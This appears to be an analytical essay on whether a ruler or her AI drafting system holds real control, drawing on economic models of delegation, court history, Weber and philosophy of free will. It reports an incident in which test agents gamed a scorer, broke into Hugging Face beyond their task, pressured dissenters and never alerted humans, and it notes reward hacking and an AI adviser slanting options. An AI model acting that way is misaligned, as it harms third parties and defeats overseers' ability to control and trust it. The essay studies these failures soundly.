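How much control the ruler gets from her power to dismiss the system depends heavily on how she would make decisions without it. Suppose each decision that suits her counts as 1 and each that doesn't counts as −1. With the system, 90 decisions suit her and 10 don't, for a net score of 80. Before the system arrived, her staff achieved a net score of 70, but most of them have since left. Those who remain could prepare only 20 decisions a year, all of which would suit her, so dismissing the system now would lower her score from 80 to 20.

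The system's work could therefore get much worse before she had reason to dismiss it. The break-even point is 60 decisions that suit her and 40 that don't, but it would have been 85 and 15 if she had kept her old staff. Letting them go means the system can make 25 more unwelcome decisions a year before reaching that point, though her legal powers haven't changed. Whether the system is cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense depends on which outcome counts as neutral. Dismissal leaves her 20 ahead of making no decisions at all, but 50 behind the years before the system.

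The firm can also reverse decisions. It owns the system, so unless the contract says otherwise, it decides who may change the instructions and who keeps the records of past decisions. It could also threaten to withdraw the service, which would cost the ruler 60. Parliament could repeal what she signs, and a court could strike it down. By this test, at least four parties can stop a decision. The ruler is the most important of them because only she can stop it at the moment of signing, but her power to refuse a draft doesn't mean she chose what was in it.

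Even her refusals give her less control than they seem to. After a few years, many of the laws in force will be ones that the system drafted and she signed. If she refuses its new fuel tax, the old one stays, and the system may have drafted that too. To get a tax different from both, she needs to know what else is possible.

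## Is the one in control the one who supplies the information and the options?

If only the system knows which other fuel taxes would work, and how each would affect prices, revenue and voters, it may determine which tax is chosen without having any right to decide.

### Why an uninformed superior agrees

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide *formal authority* (nominal control) and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Following Weber, they argue that a party with formal authority may lack real authority when another party knows more.

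In their model, a principal and a delegate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. One would give the principal her highest profit, B, and one would give the delegate his highest private benefit, b, such as easier work or a better career. For each of them, at least one project would be disastrous. The principal investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project would yield. The delegate does the same and succeeds with probability e. He then makes a recommendation, and she chooses.

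If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If she has learned nothing, she won't pick a project herself, because she might hit on a disastrous one. But she will accept the delegate's proposal, because his favourite gives her on average a share α of her highest profit. Aghion and Tirole call α the *congruence* of their interests. Her expected payoff is therefore

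E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating.

The delegate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although she could overrule him every time.

The signing ruler fits this model if she learns enough to judge one draft in three (E = 1/3), the system always has a proposal (e = 1) and 85 percent of its drafts suit her (α = 0.85). She then has real authority over about 33 of the 100 decisions. The system has real authority over the other 67 or so, of which about 57 suit her anyway. She overrules a third of the 15 drafts that don't suit her, which gives 5 and matches her record.

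How much she investigates depends on what she would gain. Knowing the facts gives her B instead of the αe × B that she can expect from signing blind, so she investigates until

(1 − αe) × B = the marginal cost of investigating.

Let B be 1 and the marginal cost be 0.45 × E. With α at 0.85, the gain is 0.15 and she chooses E = 1/3. If the system improves and α rises to 0.95, the gain falls to 0.05 and she chooses E = 1/9. Out of 100 decisions, about 96 outcomes now match her wishes instead of 90, but she has real authority over only about 11 decisions instead of 33.

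The delegate also gains real authority when the principal is busy or in a hurry. If other work doubled the ruler's marginal cost, she would judge only one draft in six. Aghion and Tirole also consider a product that will soon be obsolete, where every day spent checking loses sales, so the principal checks it briefly and approves it. A delegate whose project she would dislike therefore has a reason to hand it in late, though she may take the lateness as a warning. A delegate with several principals can gain by playing them off against each other, but he can also lose if one of them vetoes his project.

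A delegate works harder at finding good projects when his principal is less likely to overrule him, so she can gain by taking on more subordinates than she can supervise. Aghion and Tirole remark that playing golf instead of supervising wouldn't have the same effect, because her subordinates would know she could come back and interfere. So a superior who signs most things unread may have chosen to give up control in exchange for better proposals.

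The delegate also decides how much to tell the principal. Suppose he has background information that would make her investigation easier. If she learns the facts, he gets βb, where b is his highest benefit and β is the share of it that her favourite project gives him. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite with probability e, for an expected benefit of eb. He will brief her only if β is greater than e. With β = 0.3 and e = 0.9, he keeps quiet. The principal then lacks information when their interests differ, which is when she needs it most.

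An uninformed principal keeps some power. If the delegate can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve his project until he shows that it isn't harmful. That protects her from harmful projects, but he still chooses among the rest.

### One proposal, or nothing

Even a ruler who knows exactly what each draft would do may get little of what she wants if someone else decides which drafts she sees. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this in local referenda on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget, whom they call the *agenda setter*, proposes a figure, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. Only the official may propose a budget, so voters can't hold out for the one they would like best.

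Suppose the possible fuel taxes lie on a line, with the ruler's ideal at 0 and the present tax, which she thinks is far too low, at −6. She dislikes a tax more the further it is from 0, so she will sign anything from −6 to 6. (She is indifferent at 6, and we assume, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that she accepts.) A proposer whose ideal is 10 offers 6, the highest tax she will accept. A proposer whose ideal is 2 offers 2. If she can amend drafts freely, she changes the tax to 0. She approves a tax in all three cases, but in the first she is no better off than under the present tax.

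The present tax makes a large difference, as the table shows.

| Present tax | Taxes she would sign | Result if the proposer wants 10 | Result if the proposer wants 2 | Result if she can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 to 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| −6 | −6 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The worse the present situation, the more she will put up with to escape it. Romer and Rosenthal proved a similar result for referenda and concluded, surprisingly, that voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them. The ruler could likewise gain by giving up part of her veto. If she let her treasury raise the tax from −6 to −2 on its own authority, she would then refuse anything above 2, and the proposer who wants 10 would have to offer 2 instead of 6.

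Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fall-back and that everyone knows what it is, but an adviser may be the only one who knows. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends their model to this case. Suppose the ruler thinks that if she refuses the draft, the tax is equally likely to stay at −2 or, if a court strikes part of it down, to fall to −6. Only the system knows which will happen. Refusing would leave her on average 4 away from her ideal of 0, so she would sign a tax of 4. If the court was never going to act, that tax is worse for her than the −2 she already had.

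In Banks's model, the ruler can learn from the proposal itself. If the system offered 6 only when the court was about to act, she could infer from the offer that she should accept it. But a system that wants 10 would like her to accept 6 whether or not the court is about to act, so she has reason to doubt that inference.

The right to amend would solve her problem only if she could use it. She has to know that a tax of 0 is possible and how to write it, and an uninformed ruler who rewrites the draft may end up at −8. The two models therefore describe the same adviser at different points, since the one who knows the options usually chooses which of them to present. (In a voting body a proposer can do even better. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that under broad conditions one who can make a series of proposals gets her favourite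 outcome from any starting point.)

### Rulers and the people who briefed them

Rulers have sometimes tried to act without their advisers, and the results are evidence about who had been in control. The table lists five cases in which the ruler held the title.

| Ruler and adviser | Access to the ruler | Information | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Merovingian kings and the mayors of the palace | Largely the mayors | Largely the mayors, though kings still heard lawsuits | The mayors |
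| Emperor Sanjō and Fujiwara no Michinaga | Michinaga, through his family's marriages | Michinaga read state papers first | Neither had a large army |
| The Tianqi emperor and Wei Zhongxian | Wei and the emperor's former nurse | Wei's office handled the emperor's papers | Wei ran the secret police in the emperor's name |
| Louis XIII and Cardinal Richelieu | Richelieu and his enemies | Richelieu, with rivals also reporting | The king |
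| Frederick the Great and his officials | Many people | The officials, on local matters | The king |

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, until 751. Their *mayor of the palace* began as the manager of the royal household. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, wrote that the last kings had only a title, an allowance from the mayor and one small estate. They sat on the throne, received ambassadors and, as if on their own authority, gave the answers they had been taught or even ordered to give.

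Einhard had reasons to describe the Merovingian kings this way. Brittain (2025) points out that Einhard was writing two generations after their dynasty ended, at the court of Charlemagne, whose ancestors were mayors of the palace, and that earlier accounts describe active and violent kings. Fouracre, in *Comparing the resources of the Merovingian and Carolingian states*, adds that Einhard's passage doesn't show that the state had grown poor, since Einhard says its wealth and power had passed to the mayors. Fouracre also says that the surviving records make the two dynasties hard to compare.

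Court records are better evidence because nobody wrote them to justify a change of dynasty. *0697 Childebert III. für Tussonval, Placitum* catalogues a case that the royal court heard at Compiègne on 14 March 697 against Drogo, a son of the mayor, Pippin, over the estate of Noisy-sur-Oise. The court found for the monastery claiming the estate. In 709 it also found against the agents of Pippin's other son, Grimoald, in a dispute with the abbey of Saint-Denis over market tolls. But scholars class the 709 case as a staged suit, brought to get a royal document confirming rights the parties already agreed on. And unless Pippin wanted his son to win, the 697 case doesn't show that the king could defy him, since a mayor might accept the loss of an estate to keep the court's good name.

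Kings who pushed harder could be in danger. Fouracre cites a saint's life that says an attempt to levy tribute on the cities justified the killing of a ruler in the 670s. The killing shows the limits of the ruler's power, but it also suggests that he was more than a puppet, since his opponents thought he might succeed. The mayors' office could become an empty title too. Brill's *The Succession* describes how, when Pippin died in 714, the office belonged to his six-year-old grandson Theudoald, and Pippin's widow Plectrude governed in the boy's name. Charles Martel, Pippin's son by another woman, then took power by force.

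Historians still disagree about how weak the kings were. *'Do-Nothing Kings'* (Palmer, 2025) connects their poor reputation to a preference for administration over war. *墨洛温王朝中后期“王权虚无论”考议*, a Chinese article on whether the later kings' power was empty, finds gaps in both the traditional and revisionist accounts. It concludes that the kings kept some visible power from the mid-seventh century on, while a defective system of succession gradually weakened the basis of their rule. In 751 another Pippin, the son of the mayor Charles Martel, took the crown. The Frankish royal annals report that he first asked the pope whether a king without power should keep the title, and that the pope said the man with the power should have it. Some historians doubt that this exchange took place.

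The Fujiwara family in Japan relied on marriage more than on force. Its leaders married their daughters to emperors and acted as regents for the grandsons, who often grew up in their mothers' family homes. Fujiwara no Michinaga (966–1028) also had the right to read state documents before they reached the emperor. When Emperor Sanjō made a consort of his own choice empress in 1012, most senior courtiers stayed away from the ceremony and attended Michinaga's daughter instead. As Sanjō's eyesight failed, Michinaga pressed him to step down, and in 1016 he gave way to Michinaga's young grandson.

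Aghion and Tirole suggest that an observer could measure real authority by finding out whom people in an organisation court, and the ceremony of 1012 is an example of such courting. But Michinaga's influence depended on the birth of grandsons. In 1068 Go-Sanjō became the first emperor in about 170 years whose mother was not a Fujiwara, because the regent's daughters had borne no surviving heir. A year later he set up an office to examine the title deeds of private estates, which gave the throne its own information about who owned land. Historians disagree about how hard the office pressed the Fujiwara. They have largely abandoned an older theory that the family governed Japan from its household office, because the Council of State continued to handle public business. The regents may have had more control over who became emperor than over what the government did.

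In China, the Tianqi emperor came to the throne in 1620 at the age of 14. Senior ministers drafted replies to officials' reports, and palace eunuchs often wrote the final versions in red ink on the emperor's behalf. The eunuch Wei Zhongxian gained a post in the office that wrote these final versions, and then command of the secret police. In 1624 the official Yang Lian accused him of 24 crimes. The emperor backed Wei, and Yang died in prison the next year. Provincial officials soon began building shrines to Wei while he was still alive.

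The Tianqi emperor died in 1627, and his 16-year-old brother sent Wei away from court within three months. Wei killed himself on the way to exile. His police had made him feared throughout the empire but did nothing to save him, because they took orders in the emperor's name. The Tianqi emperor could presumably have dismissed him just as easily. It is uncertain whether he kept Wei because Wei deceived him or because he liked what Wei was doing, and much of the surviving account comes from the faction Wei persecuted.

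Louis XIII of France surprised people who thought he was a puppet. As a boy he left government to his mother, Marie de' Medici, and her favourite, Concino Concini. In 1617, at 15, he approved a plan to arrest Concini, and the captain of the guard killed Concini. In November 1630 his mother demanded that he dismiss his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu. Courtiers thought she had won and hurried to congratulate her allies. The next day, Louis confirmed Richelieu in office and had the most prominent of his rivals arrested. The episode became known as the Day of the Dupes. The courtiers had applied Aghion and Tirole's test to themselves and got the wrong answer.

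Novelists portrayed Louis as a weak king controlled by Richelieu, while more recent biographers tend to describe a partnership in which the king set the limits. The events of 1630 partly support the biographers' view. Louis could have dismissed Richelieu after hearing the case against him from people who knew the government well. His choice to keep him shows that Richelieu's position depended on the king's judgement. It doesn't show who devised the policies, and Louis may still have approved many measures he didn't understand because he trusted his minister.

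### Weber on monarchs and officials

Favourites like these depended on one person's favour, but Weber thought a permanent body of trained officials was harder to escape. In an essay of 1918, translated into Polish as *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne* (Weber, 1996), he argued that real rule in a modern state consists of everyday administration rather than parliamentary speeches or royal pronouncements, and so inevitably rests with officials. According to *Max Weber*, an introduction to his account, the people who coined the word "bureaucracy" wanted to suggest a servant trying to become the master.

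In *Economy and Society*, Max Weber compared a ruler facing officials to an amateur facing experts, and added that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose orders to abolish serfdom failed because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Frederick had an army and an undisputed right to dismiss anyone, but he couldn't check every village, so he couldn't easily tell which officials had disobeyed.

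Frederick relied on noble landowners to officer his army, and they depended on the labour of serfs. He may instead have dropped the matter because he cared less about serfdom than about them. It is hard to tell whether an order failed because officials buried it or because the ruler stopped insisting on it.

Weber concluded that a constitutional king often has more influence than an absolute one. Critics in parliament and the press tell a constitutional king what his officials are doing, while an absolute monarch hears about it only from the officials. Weber also described how some rulers tried to protect themselves by forming councils in which experts checked one another. Frederick William I, Frederick the Great's father, had his ministers put their advice in writing and answered with notes in the margin, after consulting a small personal staff.

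Dismissing the chief adviser didn't always change the arrangement. Kaiser Wilhelm II opposed the principle that every minister's business should go through the head of the government before it reached him. He forced Bismarck from office in 1890, but Weber says he soon had to give up his attack on the principle. Bismarck's successor would therefore control the same channel to the Kaiser.

Weber didn't think officials had power over rulers simply because rulers couldn't do without them, since slave owners couldn't do without their slaves either. His account is limited as evidence because his stories about kings illustrate the idea but don't test it. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) also argues that his model of bureaucracy is an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified concept for comparing cases, and shouldn't be read as a description.

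### A second source and the means to dismiss

These cases suggest that an adviser's information gives the adviser control only while the ruler lacks either a second source of information or the means to dismiss the adviser. Sanjō had other nobles around him who disliked Michinaga, but he had no way to remove Michinaga. The Tianqi emperor could have removed Wei but apparently saw no reason to. Louis XIII had both a second source and the means, so keeping Richelieu was his own decision. Frederick could dismiss officials but had too little information from the villages to know when he should.

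A reliable second source of information is hard to get. A ruler who checks for herself spends the time that delegating was meant to save, and an outsider who raises the alarm may have reasons to mislead her. Lupia and McCubbins note that anyone who reports has the opportunity to lie, so a legislature has to consider whether that person also has a motive for lying. Marie de' Medici knew a great deal about Richelieu's government, but her son, Louis XIII, was well aware of her motive for attacking Richelieu.

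The historical record also covers only some of the rulers who relied on advisers. Chroniclers wrote about the quarrels, the killings and the favourites who fell, but paid little attention to rulers who spent decades contentedly signing what their advisers gave them.

### Where an AI adviser resembles a favourite

The signing ruler's system resembles Wei's office and Michinaga's right to read documents first. She gets the information she needs through it, and it can choose which options reach her and may even affect which of them she wants. Like the officials Weber described, it keeps the records. But it has no army or family, and the police would not obey it without her signature. Judging by what happened in 1627, she should be able to remove it more easily than Sanjō could have removed Michinaga.

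But unlike most favourites, a system can keep its power when the ruler dies or is replaced, because the successor would inherit it along with its files and a staff used to working with it. If every paper still had to pass through a single system, changing the firm that supplies it would be like replacing Bismarck with another chancellor.

Favourites also had interests that others could recognise. Courtiers knew that Michinaga wanted his grandsons on the throne, so they could guess when his advice was suspect. It is harder to guess which subjects, if any, an AI system might give slanted advice on. The firm's interests are easier to guess, so the ruler would have some idea of where to look for slanted advice, such as in drafts on public contracts or software regulation.

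AI systems also make it easier to propose things. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, an official has to give something up to propose a new policy, so a legislator who receives a proposal can infer that the official expects to gain at least as much from it. A system can draft a hundred alternatives with almost no effort, so a draft is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about it. This could help the ruler, because she could ask for ten different fuel taxes instead of having to choose between a single proposal and nothing. But if the same system writes all ten, it still chooses the range, and a system that wants a tax of 10 might offer her only taxes from 5 to 6.

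The system's speed and scale weaken her control. Suppose she has time to study only 33 drafts a year closely. If the system produced 10,000 a year and 15 percent still didn't suit her, she would correct about 5, as she does now, and sign the other 1,495 or so. The theory of real authority doesn't predict that trying harder would help her, since each draft would get less of her time. It does offer one reason for hope. Aghion and Tirole's principal holds back from checking partly to keep her delegate motivated, and she wouldn't need to do that with a system that drafts equally well whether or not she overrules it.

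The largest difference is that one system can advise every ministry, the parliamentary library and the audit office on the same morning, which no favourite could do. Weber's kings kept their experts in check by having them contradict one another, and this works only if the experts can make different mistakes. Suppose the system misdescribes the options in 10 of 100 files. If the finance ministry studies the same files separately and makes the same mistake in about one of those 10, only about 1 file in 100 will mislead the ruler without anyone noticing. If the ministry writes its opinion with the same system, all 10 could, because both opinions would come from one source. A rival firm's system would be a better check, provided that it didn't learn from the same records and make the same mistakes. She could check whether the two systems make the same mistakes by giving both of them old files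 whose outcomes her remaining staff already know.

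## Is the one in control the one who set the goal?

On one view, the party in control is the one whose goal everyone else is carrying out. The ruler may rely on the system for information and options, but she chose the goal. If she asked for safer roads and the system drafted a lower speed limit, the system seems to be working for her, as a builder works for the person who ordered the house.

To *originate* a goal is to be its source, and to *execute* it is to choose and take the steps that achieve it. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the station originates the goal, and the driver picks the route. The passenger seems to be in charge because what the driver does depends on the passenger's goal. If the passenger had asked for the airport, the driver would have gone there instead, but a different driver would still have gone to the station. Chin and colleagues define control as setting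 goals and reliably achieving them, and add that goals form a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher ones. A driver who decides to avoid the bridge also sets a goal, but only to serve the passenger's.

### How much a broad instruction leaves open

The passenger's instruction settles nearly everything he cares about, which a head of government's instruction rarely does. Suppose there are 1,000 possible road-safety policies, and the ruler asks for one that cuts deaths by a tenth without raising taxes. That leaves 100, and the system picks one of them. We can measure each party's contribution in *bits*, where one bit of selection halves the number of options. Narrowing N options to n takes log₂(N/n) bits, so

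the ruler supplies log₂(1,000/100) ≈ 3.3 bits, and

the system supplies log₂(100/1) ≈ 6.6 bits.

The system has done two thirds of the selecting, although the goal was hers.

But this count ignores how much the options differ. Suppose the ruler would score the 900 policies she ruled out at 0 on average, and the remaining 100 at between 7 and 9, with an average of 8. A policy drawn at random from all 1,000 would score 0.8 on average. Her instruction raises that to 8, and the system's best choice adds only 1 more. Her instruction therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement, though it supplied only a third of the bits. If the 100 policies had instead ranged from −40 to 56, with the same average, the system's choice would have mattered far more than hers.

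The count also depends on how finely we divide the options. If each policy could be worded in eight ways, the system would choose from 800 drafts and supply 9.6 bits, even if nobody cared about the wording. Her share would stay at 3.3 bits.

The count can also give the system credit for her choices. Suppose she had asked for the cheapest policy that met her conditions. The system would still have to search through 100 policies, but any competent system with the right figures would return the same one. Her instruction would then have supplied all 10 bits, and the system would only have done the arithmetic. Execution can take a great deal of work without adding any choice. (If the system also estimates the costs, it gets some of the choice back.)

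### Layers of goals

Today's AI systems get their goals from several parties. Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on a language model. The developer trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The travel company, which is the *operator* because it deploys the model, gives the assistant written instructions to offer only partner hotels. A customer, the *user*, asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon. The assistant then decides to compare flights from two airports, which is a *subgoal* that nobody mentioned.

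Different tests of origination pick out different parties here.

| Test of who originated the goal | Party it picks out |
|---|---|
| Whose goal came first? | The developer |
| Who asked for this trip? | The customer |
| Who ruled out the other hotels? | The travel company |
| Who thought of comparing airports? | The assistant |
| Whose change of mind would change the destination? | The customer |

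Counting bits doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on which options we start from. The assistant may do most of the selecting if we start from the trips on sale, but training does almost all of it if we start from every text a language model could produce, including gibberish.

The table also relies on the assumption that the system is pursuing the goals it was given. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system runs a policy that training selected because it scored well, and that the objective in a user's request is only a proxy for what the system is doing. In an old example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Its designers had chosen the reward but not that goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* attributes failures of this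 kind to a misspecified reward, which encourages a program to put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began during a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent is given software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what its models could do. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

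The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack.

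METR's investigators found that the agents already had a way to work out the answer to any task. The agents believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed so too, as Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

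METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
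| To do a job that another agent had assigned, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under test | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or records were the main motive in about 30. The investigators had no time to check the sorting closely, and OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions more. An agent's written reasoning may also not show what drove its behaviour, which is one reason to look for goals by experiment as well.

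The agents knew that OpenAI had not asked for the attack. METR found that they often described it as outside the scope of their task, and it found none that had concluded it was within scope. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be deceptive. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and in the transcripts METR searched, no agent tried to alert a human.

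Some agents also worked toward goals unrelated to their own scores. They risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that other agents could learn from. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments posted while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to that agent.

### Whose goal was it?

OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. Later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of language in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, arguing that a model's outputs result from human decisions and reflect no intent of the model's own. OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards,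 and its staff advised against stopping a run in late June, after a monitoring tool had raised an alarm. They warn that talk of rogue agents could help the company escape liability.

Their argument about responsibility is strong, and evidence about the agents' training supports part of it. OpenAI found that agents cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. It also believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

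The scoring of the test may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0 and cheating succeeds with probability p. On an impossible task, honesty scores 0 and cheating scores p on average, so an agent that seeks high scores gains by cheating however small p is. If being caught scored −1, cheating would average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the agent would gain only if cheating worked more than half the time.

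The operator's setup also mattered. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI was both developer and operator here, and a different choice in either role might have prevented the attack.

But none of this shows that anyone at OpenAI aimed to break into Hugging Face. The company set the goal of passing the test. Its training probably strengthened a different goal, satisfying the scorer by whatever means worked, which OpenAI had not chosen and was trying to train out. The agents then formed the subgoal of attacking Hugging Face and passed it to one another. The ruler's instruction supplies 3.3 bits only if the system stays within the 100 policies that fit it. OpenAI's instruction ruled out attacks on other companies, but the agents chose one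 anyway, so on that point its instruction did not narrow what they did. OpenAI can still be responsible for the damage.

Human decisions produced the agents' behaviour, but that isn't enough to show that humans control it. Parents' decisions help to produce whatever their children do as adults, and we don't usually conclude that the parents control it.

### Goals that come from somewhere else

The ruler's own goals have sources too. She may care about road deaths because a cousin died in a crash, or because her party's pollsters found that voters do. Her mother may have taught her to care about strangers, and someone taught her mother. If control required a goal that came from nobody else, we could trace each goal back through earlier influences and never find anyone in control. So the origin of a goal can't by itself determine who is in control.

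Rules that only require goals to come from humans can fail to keep humans in control. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) say that people must define the central aims of AI systems and that those aims should not emerge "independently through algorithms". They also want society as a whole, rather than programmers alone, to decide whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash. But if an AI system had already persuaded most citizens of its own view, a vote would satisfy the rule and still adopt the system's goal.

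Philosophers of free will have studied such cases for decades in *manipulation arguments*. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a man, Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons after weighing up what to do. In the first version, neuroscientists directly produce his selfish reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so as a child. In the last, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first version and that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that matters, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the last version either.

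Some opponents reject the starting point. Michael McKenna argued in 2008 that we should start with the ordinary Plum, who seems at least possibly responsible, and reason back to the manipulated one. If the manipulated Plum has all the normal powers of deliberation, he may be responsible too. Others look for a difference between the versions. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines Ann, a philosopher devoted to her work, and Beth, an equally gifted colleague with more varied interests. The dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values and is just as content with them. Mele holds that Ann lives by those values autonomously and Beth does not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to judge and shape her own values. Upbringing is different on this view because a small child has little such capacity to bypass.

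These arguments are about responsibility, and effective control is easier to judge in one respect. Pereboom needs his neighbouring cases to be alike, but they differ clearly when the question is control. The neuroscientists had a goal, and Plum would have acted differently if they had wanted something else. In the ordinary version, nobody has that influence over him. Someone else's part in forming a person's goals therefore counts against her control when they could have chosen a different goal for her and would have succeeded in giving it to her.

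Another of Mele's examples shows how an AI developer falls short of this. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg because she can deduce that the resulting person will decide, 30 years later, to do exactly what she wants. A developer also shapes a system before it acts, but can't foresee its decisions as Diana can. OpenAI made the agents without knowing that they would attack Hugging Face, so it influenced their subgoals but didn't control them. A firm would be more like Diana if it secretly trained the ruler's system to persuade the ruler to support one particular tax, and could count on the result.

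### Endorsing a goal and being able to change it

If origin can't be the test, perhaps a goal belongs to whoever *endorses* it, meaning that she wants it and, on reflection, is content to want it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a view of this kind and thought it made no difference how a person came to have the desire. On this view, the ruler's concern for road safety is her own even though she inherited it from her mother. But Beth endorses her new values too, and so might a ruler whose adviser has quietly changed her mind.

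The philosopher John Christman proposed a stricter condition in 1991. Under it, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that formed it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Suppose, as before, that the ruler's wishes moved towards the system's drafts in 25 of 100 cases, and someone shows her how each change happened. In 18 cases, she had learned a relevant fact and would accept the change again. In the other 7, the system had left out the main objection. So only 78 drafts match wishes she can stand by, rather than the 85 that seemed to suit her. But if the system wrote the account of how her mind changed, it could make those 7 changes seem acceptable too.

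Chin and colleagues require that whoever is in control be able to revise the goal. This ability is easier to observe, since the ruler can change the goal and see what happens. She must know which goal the system is pursuing, be able to choose a different one, and see the drafts change to match. If her wish for safer roads came from her mother, but she could drop it tomorrow and the drafts would change, its origin barely reduces her control.

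OpenAI lacked this ability in July. It could write new instructions for the next test, but in the current test the agents' goal had already moved away from their instructions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they had left their original task for the work of the group. Until OpenAI knew what the goal had become, it could only have stopped the run.

The agents revised their goals, but that is weak evidence that they controlled them. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm real systems. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent dropped its objection. If a goal changes whenever someone applies pressure, that person at least partly controls it. Revising a goal counts as control to the extent that the agent does it for reasons it can examine. The same test separates the ruler's 18 changes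 of mind from the other 7.

She can regain some of the choice she gave up with a broad instruction by asking for revisions. Suppose she reads the system's proposal, sees that it would burden rural drivers most, and asks for one that doesn't. If that leaves 20 of the 100 policies, she has now supplied log₂(1,000/20) ≈ 5.6 bits and the system 4.3. Each further objection increases her share, provided she can find out what to object to without relying on the system.

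## Can a causal experiment show whose agency is at work?

Signatures, approval rates and the reasons AI agents write down all come from observation. An experiment can go further by changing what someone's actions lead to. If that person then acts differently, those outcomes were among their reasons for acting.

Researchers plan such experiments with *causal models*. Everything that can vary is a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while everything else stayed the same. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as Carey and Everitt's "do" set the order to shut down. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

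*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these models to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A shop that sets prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

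### Moving the cheese

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

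p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it goes right. But a mouse that always turned right out of habit would also go right. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to change the ice or the cheese.

| Chance of going where it means to (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
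|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
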